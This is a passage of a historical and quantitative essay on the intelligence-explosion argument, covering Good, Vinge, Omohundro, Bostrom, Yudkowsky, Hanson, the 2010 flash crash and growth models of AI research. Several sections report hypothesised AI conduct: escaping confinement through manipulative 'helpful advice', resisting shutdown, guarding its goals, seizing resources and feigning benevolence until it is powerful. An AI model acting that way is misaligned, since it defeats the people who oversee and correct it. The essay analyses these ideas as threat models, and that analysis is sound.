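Good read the cyberneticians. In 1959 he cited Ashby, McCulloch and von Neumann, and repeated something Wiener had told him about the origins of McCulloch's work on neurons. In 1965 he cited Ashby again, several other British cyberneticians, and a paper from the last Macy conference. But he cited them on matters other than runaway feedback. He took from Ashby the view that a very wide range of machines might behave intelligently if they had enough connections, and the Macy paper was about measuring the information in a sentence. His 1965 references include nothing by Richardson, Bateson or Wiener, who had written about runaway in human affairs.

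Good devoted a section of the paper to "regeneration", which he used in the telegraph engineer's sense of rebuilding a clean signal from a noisy one. This process removes deviations and has nothing to do with the intelligence explosion. The word could easily mislead because radio engineers used it to mean positive feedback, and Bateson borrowed it from them to describe vicious circles.

Good's references are an imperfect guide to what influenced him, however, because he could have heard almost any of these ideas in conversation. Neither of his papers cites Turing, although the two men had broken German naval codes together at Bletchley Park during the war and were later colleagues at Manchester. Both also belonged to the Ratio Club, a British discussion group on cybernetics that first met in September 1949. *The Ratio Club*, by Husbands and Holland, quotes Ashby's journal, where he wrote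 that the club allowed "no professors and only young people". McCulloch gave the opening talk, according to *Warren McCulloch and the British cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012). Ashby was a founding member and attended a Macy conference in 1952 at McCulloch's invitation, according to the University of Illinois Archives.

If anyone directly influenced Good, it was therefore most likely Turing. Turing published the comparison with a critical pile in 1950 and knew Good well, and Good's report also uses the term "critical size". But Turing meant the point at which one idea leads to more than one other, while Good meant the size at which a mechanical brain becomes useful. Good wrote about the explosion separately, in the preceding paragraph. Turing more plausibly influenced Good's general expectation that machines would overtake people, which Turing had voiced in 1951, than his argument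 about design.

Good may also have drawn the comparison from common knowledge. After August 1945 any newspaper reader knew that a chain reaction needs a critical mass, and Turing, von Neumann and Good all used the comparison within about ten years. Good also had a professional reason to think of it, because he was an expert on the mathematics of cascades, in which each member of a generation produces a random number of successors. He published a paper on cascades in 1949. The same mathematics describes neutrons in a nuclear reactor and the dying out of family names. In 1965 he cited his later work on cascades in polymers, long molecules that suddenly join into a gel once they have enough links.

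The argument itself is so short that people could plausibly have invented it independently. Anyone who supposes that a machine can do all intellectual work, and notices that designing machines is intellectual work, has most of the argument. Good found it "curious" that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction, which suggests he had met it there. lukeprog's timeline includes John W. Campbell's 1932 story *The Last Evolution*, in which machines create their own successors.

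These explanations don't exclude one another. Good most likely took the image of an explosion from common knowledge and his own mathematics, and either worked out the argument about design himself or developed it from fiction, with some encouragement from talking to Turing. He got colleagues and a theory of the brain from cybernetics, but there is no good evidence that he got the idea of runaway from it. He applied the vocabulary of feedback to the cortex, but when he described machines designing better machines, he wrote only of an explosion.

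## Runaway improvement joined to misdirected goals, 1993 to 2025

Until the 1990s, the fear of runaway improvement and the fear of misdirected goals mostly appeared in separate arguments. Good described machines that designed better machines, and he hoped they would be docile. Wiener's example was a bottle factory that pursued the wrong goal but never grew.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought runaway improvement and misdirected goals closer together in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's argument in full. He found an earlier use of the word "singularity" in Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to von Neumann, which recalls a conversation about technology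 accelerating toward a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge himself considered the creation of superhuman minds essential to the singularity.

Vinge, who used the word "runaway" four times, expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and wrote that Good had captured its essence. "Exponential" is slightly wrong, because Vinge also expected each generation of minds to arrive faster than the last, which is hyperbolic growth. He thought that if nobody could automate the design of better hardware, the world would have very powerful machines but no runaway, because the machines' power would not feed back into designing better machines.

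Vinge did not think anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He compared it to a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly. One minute for them is almost two years for the prisoner, who has plenty of time to devise "helpful advice" that leads to escape. He also argued that strict rules would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. He did not explain what goals the machine would have once it was free, and drew mostly on analogies with how people treat animals.

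### A chess robot with a reason to grow

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), by the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still be harmful. It attributes this danger to "drives", by which Omohundro meant tendencies that will be present in a sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted".

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on the paper, Omohundro gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It has a reason to improve its own algorithms, because it would play better from then on, and a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more chess. Space, matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, including chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. The robot also has a reason to protect its goal from change,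 since a future version that preferred checkers would play less chess.

How strong the motive is depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Suppose it wants to play as many games as possible in the next T years. It can play, or it can spend its time on improvements that raise its speed of play by 10 percent a year, compounded continuously. If it improves for u years and then plays, the total, measured in years of play at its original speed, is

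e^(0.1u) × (T − u)

This is largest when T − u is 10. If T is 100, the robot's best plan is to improve itself for 90 years and play chess for the last ten. It then plays about 81,000 years' worth of games instead of 100. Someone watching for only the first 90 years would see no chess. If T is less than 10, the robot should start playing at once and never improve itself.

This reverses the 1943 picture, in which effort shrinks as the goal gets nearer. The robot's goal has no final condition, so there is no error to reduce. Each gain in ability makes the next one larger, and the goal gives the robot a reason to pursue these gains and to remove whatever might slow it down. Omohundro said such a system would treat barriers to self-modification as "problems to solve".

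Omohundro used the expected utility theory of von Neumann and later economists to support the idea of a maximizing machine. An agent that does not act as if it were maximizing something can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever.

The theory does not specify what the agent values, however. A machine that assigns one point to a room at 20 degrees and none to anything else also satisfies the theory. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a limited goal may not be safe. A machine told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it may keep gathering resources to check if it values the last bit of certainty above everything the checking uses up. A machine that accepts 99.9 percent certainty has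 a reason to stop.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, combined Omohundro's drives with Good's intelligence explosion. They thought the danger was that a machine might have other uses for the energy and materials people need, not that robots would rebel out of resentment. Such a machine might also imitate benevolence until it was powerful, since people might destroy it if it showed its aims early.

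The argument depends on both runaway improvement and misdirected goals. If a misdirected machine stays weak, people keep the chance to turn back, which Wiener had valued, but they lose it if the machine improves faster than they can react. Rapid improvement is no disaster if the machine's goal is good. Bostrom (2012) defended the argument's two claims about goals. His "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones.

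### The first reactor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), illustrated the explosion with a story about a nuclear reactor. His November 2008 blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* described how Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The loop gain was k, the average number of further fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile.

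On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, the team slowly withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod. Each time they moved it, the neutron count rose and levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the trace would not level off. With k at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, until he shut the pile down.

With k at 0.9994, one extra neutron leads to about 1,700 neutrons in total before the reaction dies away, but at 1.0006 the reaction doubles fourteen times in 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold. Yudkowsky argued that the difference between the two settings looks trivial to anyone who doesn't know about the threshold.

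*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) adds that about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late, when the products of fission decay. Without them, k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second and grown about a millionfold in two seconds. The speed of a runaway therefore depends on both the gain and the time each trip round the loop takes. For an AI, rewriting software would be a fast trip and building a chip factory a slow one.

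Yudkowsky insisted that he was not arguing by analogy. A physicist can add identical bricks, but a programmer has to find a new improvement each time. Tyrrell, a reader of the 2008 post, objected that Fermi was confident because he had a theory that predicted what would happen at layer 57, whereas Yudkowsky could only warn that thresholds exist. Yudkowsky conceded much of this in 2013, when he wrote that nobody understood the possible designs for minds well enough to make a prediction like Fermi's.

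He also pointed out a difference that makes the AI case worse. If someone pushes a control rod into a nuclear pile, "the bricks will not try to shove the rod back out", but an AI with a reason to grow might resist attempts to restrain it. Amplification and damping in a reactor don't depend on what anybody wants, whereas in the combined argument the AI's goal affects both.

### Returns on thought

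Yudkowsky's 2013 report replaces neutrons with "cognitive reinvestment", the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence. It sets out three possibilities:

- **k below 1, a "fizzle".** Each further gain needs exponentially more work. If 1,000 units of work yield a gain equal to their logarithm, which is 3, then reinvesting those 3 raises the yield to only 3.0013.
- **k slightly above 1, a "combustion".** AI gradually takes over the world's mental work, and the economy grows faster. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy might double in between a month and a year.
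- **k well above 1 on a short loop, an "explosion".** One system rewrites its own software, or buys or steals more computers, and pulls far ahead before anyone builds a new factory.

Yudkowsky supported the third possibility by appealing to human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements apparently did not become much harder for evolution to find. He added that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make such upgrades. He called the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It shows at most that evolution, which is slow and cannot plan, had not run out of improvements by the time it produced humans. Engineers may find the easy improvements faster and therefore run out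 earlier.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion at length on a blog in 2008, and a collection published by an institute, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), brought the debate to a wider audience. Hanson did not dispute that machines would eventually do most mental work better than people. He doubted that the explosion would be "local", with a small team that has a tiny share of the world's resources finding one big innovation in AI design and quickly overtaking everyone else. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of this scenario.

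Hanson's reason was that innovation rarely works like this. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought the research on innovation showed mostly "lots of little things" and only occasionally something bigger. A team that depends on thousands of small advances made elsewhere cannot grow much faster than the people who make them. If a team produces one thousandth of the advances it uses, and its AI makes it ten times as productive, the supply of those advances rises by only 0.9 percent.

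Hanson also thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks much too long, but his objection doesn't depend on the date. It depends on where the feedback loop closes, and the two men could both be right about different machines. If an AI still needs other people's chips, data and discoveries, the loop runs through the whole economy. If it can produce most of what it needs by itself, the team's share rises from a thousandth to nearly the whole, and Hanson's reason for expecting slow local growth disappears.

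In a local explosion, one machine's goal may decide what happens to everybody, but in Hanson's version no single goal does. Rapid growth could still cause great harm in his version.

### Chalmers's defeaters and Bostrom's ratio

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into premises so that opponents had to say which one they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine with at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within further decades. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision to stop.

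The last step assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence. He recognized that this could fail if each gain was smaller than the last. He also noted that if the argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. An explosion in one ability need not improve others, so a series of machines could become vastly better at programming without becoming any wiser.

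Chalmers said that most feedback loops in nature "run out of steam" because resources such as energy are limited. He did not expect this one to run out soon, and thought it was most likely to stop because people refused to build AI+ or AI+ refused to build its successor. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try to stop such research because a foreign power might then get there first, which is the kind of fear that Richardson's fear term represents.

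Omohundro's argument seems to remove one of these defeaters, since it implies that almost every machine would have a motive to improve itself. But it also supplies a new one, because a machine that wants to protect its goal has a reason not to build a more intelligent successor until it is sure the successor will share that goal. Omohundro expected systems to think very carefully before modifying themselves. A machine that could not solve this problem might hold back for the same reason that people should. Goal preservation would then damp the feedback loop, although cautious machines might lose to reckless ones in competition.

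In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the speed of the process into one formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point where the system begins to contribute more than they do. The first project to pass it might get so far ahead that its machine's goal determines the future.

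Suppose the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its own ability. It starts at 1 and improves at first by 0.1 a year. The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance changes:

| Recalcitrance | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion as ability rises | 2.0 | 10 | Formula reaches infinity in year 10 |
| Stays constant | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Rises in proportion to ability | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
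| Rises with the square of ability | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Only the first row gives hyperbolic growth. The formula helps locate a disagreement, since Yudkowsky and a sceptic can both accept it but disagree about which row applies. Researchers cannot use it to make predictions, however, until somebody measures recalcitrance independently. If they infer recalcitrance from the rate of improvement, the formula fits any history.

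A later critique, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines the hypothesis by a quantity, the accelerating growth of that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. None of these concerns the machine's goals, so someone can reject the hypothesis and still worry about misdirected goals, or accept it and be optimistic.

### Who cited the cyberneticians

Vinge's essay, Chalmers's paper, the 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues and Yudkowsky's 2013 report all cite Good, but their reference lists do not include Wiener, Ashby, Bateson or Maruyama. Vinge used the phrase "Intelligence Amplification" for improvements to human ability without mentioning Ashby's intelligence amplifier. Yudkowsky took the story of the reactor from Richard Rhodes's 1986 history of the atomic bomb, and his reference list does not include Turing's comparison of minds with atomic piles.

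The missing citations suggest that the cybernetic study of runaway did not directly influence the modern argument, though these writers may still have met its ideas, which were in general circulation by then. Von Neumann is the clearest link to the Macy conferences. Vinge and Chalmers cite Ulam's report of what he said, and Omohundro credits him with the foundations of utility theory, which replaced the steersman of 1943 with an agent that maximizes.

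The modern argument resembles Bateson's worry about maximizing and Wiener's about machines with the wrong purpose. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quoted Wiener's warning in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about machines that pursue the wrong objective.

### Danger without a bad goal

The older view, that danger lies in the interaction itself, persisted. Its best-known example involving machines is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events of that afternoon in a joint report in September.

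At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The resales counted as volume, so the program sold faster.

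Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands n times within a minute, counting the first sale. Each contract sold then adds 0.09n contracts to the program's sales in the next minute, so the loop gain is 0.09n. If n is 5, the gain is 0.45 and the selling settles. If n is 15, the gain is 1.35 and the selling rate grows about 4.5 times in five minutes. Selling starts to run away when n is just over 11. No trader inside one firm could have seen that n had passed this threshold, because n depends on what all the other traders do.

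As prices fell, many buyers withdrew, which made the fall worse. The futures dropped by more than 5 percent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in them for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price recovered even though the program was still selling.

People still disagree about the causes. The exchange's operator objected to the emphasis on one large order. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing orders he meant to cancel, including some on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. In a 2017 study, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-speed traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This fits the older view well, since the programs took part in a crash while trading as they did on any other day.

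The selling program was almost exactly a purposeful machine as defined in 1943. Its final condition was the sale of 75,000 contracts, and it stopped when it reached that total, about 20 minutes after it began. It did not improve itself or resist anyone. Wiener would have objected that its instructions ignored the price, and a price limit might well have prevented the worst of the crash. But selling in proportion to trading volume is a sensible rule when the program's own sales don't drive that volume.

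*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, extends this concern to more capable systems. It distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail: agents that share a goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents may collude when people want them to compete. The report includes feedback loops among the causes and uses the flash crash as an example. The first kind of failure matters most for the argument about goals, because agents with the same goal can still cause harm. For example, two cars that are both steering to avoid a collision can hit each other if they swerve toward the same side.

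*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people to work, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas. If AI does these things more cheaply, that dependence weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to workers. It may then make rules that favour more automation, which further reduces the revenue from wages. This can happen without any machine seeking power or any sudden jump in AI ability.

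This resembles Wiener's 1948 complaint that large societies lack regulators, except that Kulveit and colleagues described regulators that exist and may fail. Strikes and elections are negative feedback, but a strike has no effect on an employer who doesn't need the strikers. One reply is that people who own helpful AI systems could ask them to watch for this drift and suggest a remedy. That would help people notice the problem, but a country that acted alone on this advice might lose business to its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also gave the direction of each link but not its strength, so, as with Maruyama's diagram of a city, it is unclear whether the loop runs away or settles after a limited change.

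### What each view would count as a safe system

In the 1943 picture, a machine with a definite goal limits itself. Wiener would have added that the goal must be the one people really want, and that someone must be able to interrupt the machine.

Yudkowsky would not have accepted either condition as enough for a machine that can rewrite itself. He wanted "Friendly AI", whose good motives would remain stable however many times it modified itself. He and his colleagues compared this stability to Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people. Good behaviour is weak evidence of such stability, because a machine with bad motives might also behave well while it lacked power. Chalmers proposed building the right values into machines and developing the first ones inside virtual worlds.

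Someone who fears only amplification cares less about the machine's motives than about its loop gain. On this view, a system is safe if the gain stays below 1, or if the loop is slow enough for people to shut it down, as it was in Fermi's reactor. Hanson would look to the surrounding economy, where the main protection is that no single project can outgrow all the others.

Hammond, Kulveit and their colleagues hold that nobody can certify a system as safe by examining it on its own. The selling program of 2010 would probably have passed any test that did not include the other traders. Testers would have to examine groups of systems together, and societies would need institutions that keep responding to people after ceasing to depend on their labour.

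These standards can conflict in practice. The five-second halt worked in 2010 because none of the trading programs had a reason to prevent it. A system of the kind Omohundro described would have a reason, so a halt designed for runaway feedback might not stop it.

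## Is AI research a self-amplifying loop? 1985 to 2026

Good assumed that each generation of machines would improve the next enough to keep the process going, and Bostrom's formula included a term, recalcitrance, that nobody had measured. Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI began as a field, had already quantified the loop in 1985.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

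Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a machine that could do the work of a human computer scientist. People buy copies, the copies join the research community, and the larger community makes computing cheaper, so the same money buys more copies. Let c be the size of the community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as many machine researchers as there are human ones. Then

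dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

Solomonoff chose 0.173 so that x would double every four years if the community never grew, which was roughly how fast computing was getting cheaper. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = R + 0.087(c² − 1)

The squared term makes the growth hyperbolic, as in the doomsday formula for population. Solomonoff found that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, after 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and after 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundred times less therefore makes the wait for the "infinity point" less than five times as long. An exact solution shortens each of the three times by about a tenth of a year.

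He guessed that hardware to match one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, about equal to the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion then and $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to infinity in about 2036.

Solomonoff remarked that "infinity is a bit high" but expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold, which would bring a century's worth of inventions in a single year. In his equations, with R at 0.1, c reaches 10 about fourteen months before the infinity point and 100 six weeks before it. He also warned that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down. He had the least confidence in the steady fall in the cost of computing, which had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

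In Solomonoff's equations, each halving of cost takes the same amount of research as the one before. If each took more than twice as much as the last, the equations would no longer reach infinity. Solomonoff also knew of no machine that had closed the loop. The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, had failed to improve its own methods, and a later program called Eurisko could not devise good rules of thumb for itself.

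Solomonoff's essay describes a loop that speeds itself up, much as Good and the cyberneticians did, but it cites neither, and his sources were in AI research.

### The growth equation and r

Current models add the missing difficulty, using an equation from the economist Charles Jones's work on growth. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work it can do on a given set of chips, and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

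(dA/dt)/A = qE^λ A^(−β)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, and q is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve about 52 percent faster. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and is unrelated to the β in Richardson's equations. If β is 0.5, then once the software is twice as good, the same team improves it at 71 percent of the earlier rate.

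*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of ideas that researchers can find only once. They have already removed duplicated text from web training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If a new version needs half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expresses this by multiplying computing power by efficiency to get the amount of AI labour. E then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

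A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, so the outcome depends on whether the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the previous one. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before. With β at 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long. The table shows how many years each version needs if the first doubling takes six months.

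| Improvement in software | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 32 times | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| About 1,000 times | 3.7 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| About 1 million times | 5.6 | 10.0 | 31.9 |
| Infinite, according to the formula | 7.5 | Never | Never |

Not every paper defines r the same way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines it as 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in the left-hand column instead of 1.2, although the threshold is still 1. The paper also notes that this kind of model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, because it produces more copies of a researcher rather than a cleverer one. It treats the model as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

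The boundary at r = 1 resembles Richardson's condition for a stable arms race, αβ > kl. In both cases, the long-run outcome depends on whether an amplifying effect is stronger than a damping one, so a small difference near the threshold changes that outcome.

However, the two boundaries separate different outcomes. A stable arms race settles at some level, while an unstable one grows exponentially. In the research equation, growth is already exponential on the boundary. Below it, software keeps improving without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Above it, growth is hyperbolic. Richardson's runaway race is therefore comparable to the middle column of the table, not the left-hand one. The remedies also differ, because two governments can lower k by agreeing to fear each other less, but no agreement can change how hard ideas are to find.

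Software can still improve rapidly when r is below 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe a case they call a "fizzle", in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7. If we ignore duplicated work, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

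### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work. If human research effort has grown and software has improved at steady rates, the two effects in the equation must have balanced, and r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson cite a study of many kinds of algorithms in which the typical one became 28 percent more efficient each year. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of about 4. They advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

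They relied more on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Computer vision is the most relevant of these to today's leading systems. Epoch measured effort by counting how many people published papers in the field, and found a 90 percent range for r of 0.8 to 2.4. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical in percentage terms, the chance that r was above 1 is about five in six.

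Eth and Davidson's best guess was that r for AI software was between 1 and 4. They raised the measured values to account for improvements made after a model's main training and for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, each of which they thought might double r. These adjustments are judgments, so the upper half of the range is supported by much less evidence than the lower half. They also accepted that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what software can achieve on a fixed set of chips.

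Later work has not settled the matter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates of r both above and below 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and calls the available measures of research input and output very imperfect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses recent figures in which algorithmic efficiency and research input both triple each year, so dividing one growth rate by the other gives an r of exactly 1.

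One problem is that most estimates use the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to operate one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that nobody knows how similar the returns are on the two measures. It adds that economists have tested growth models of this kind on growth rates of a few percent a year, far below those in an intelligence explosion.

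### Whether chips hold the loop back

All these estimates come from years when computing power grew very quickly. Researchers need computing power for experiments, so some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from having more chips. If doubling labour on the same chips multiplies effective effort by only 1.4, which is half a doubling, then the gain of a fully automated loop is half the measured r. An r of 1.4 would give a gain of only 0.7.

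The bottleneck could be tighter than that. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of labour and one of computing power, and only labour increases. The table gives total research effort under two standard formulas, one in which labour can largely replace experiments and one in which it mostly can't.

| Labour | Labour can replace experiments | Labour needs experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
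| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 2.00 |

In the right-hand column, no number of AI researchers can more than double the effort, because they are all waiting for the same machines.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. Its two models gave opposite results. In the simpler model, labour could readily replace computing power. The second model assumed that useful experiments must grow with the size of the leading AI systems, and it found that labour and computing power had to increase together. Which result holds therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

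Eth and Davidson argued that AI researchers can often get more out of a fixed supply of chips. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They also pointed out that OpenAI had predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. With a large supply of AI labour, labs could also check experiments for errors before running them and stop each one once its result was clear.

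But small experiments can mislead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but relatively small ones with little. A laboratory that tested only small systems might have passed over one of the field's most important ideas. Researchers can also predict how a known design will behave at a larger scale more easily than they can recognize which new design will benefit most from that scale.

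Training time is another obstacle. If each new model takes three months to train, its developers can complete at most four rounds a year, however quickly they think. Eth and Davidson expected better algorithms to shorten training as well, but a company that uses every gain to train a larger model won't finish any sooner.

### Anthropic's acceleration

By 2026 AI was doing enough research that outsiders could look for the loop directly. From August to October, staff from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, worked inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

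The published evidence rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

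Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the report that no clear bottleneck stood in the way of recursive self-improvement, but regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

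The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist later offered a different explanation of Anthropic's speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts begun that year. OpenAI's progress also became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models show no similar speed-up until late 2025, so the same training method may have reached Anthropic later. On this account, each company sped up once, for a reason unrelated to any loop. METR itself thought causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. METR also had internal data that nostalgebraist lacked, but the public cannot see how strongly those data favour METR's explanation.

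### Faster research with a loop gain below 1

Even if METR is right about the cause, research can double in speed without running away. Suppose each doubling of AI software raises total research effort by s doublings, where s is less than 1 if AI does only part of the work. If each doubling of effort eventually produces r doublings of software, the loop gain is rs. With full automation on fixed chips, s is 1 and the gain is r.

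If people and chips continue to increase at their old rate, a constant loop gain below 1 eventually makes progress faster by a factor of

1/(1 − rs)

This is the sum of all the returns in the telephone engineers' calculation. A gain of 0.5 doubles the speed but does not keep increasing it. A speed-up of 1.9 times needs a gain of only 0.47, and a speed-up of 2.8 times, the top of METR's range, needs 0.64. If the company then stopped adding people and chips, progress would slow down.

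The calculation doesn't show that the gain is below 1, because a loop that has just crossed the threshold would also begin with a modest speed-up. The value of s is probably not constant, because each research task that AI takes over raises it. With r at 1.2, the gain passes 1 once s exceeds 0.83.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tried to measure how much better AI adds to research effort. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one point corresponds to a gain of about 15 percent in algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1, a one-point gain must therefore add about 15 percent to research effort for the improvement to sustain itself. A rough calculation from two years of progress suggests that it adds less. By the paper's own account, there is almost no direct evidence on the size of this effect, because experiments on how much AI helps people don't report results in a usable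 form.

Counts of code measure the loop gain even less directly. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that AI coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's total output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Not all of his colleagues agreed, and doubling a researcher's output does not necessarily double the rate at which models improve.

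### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

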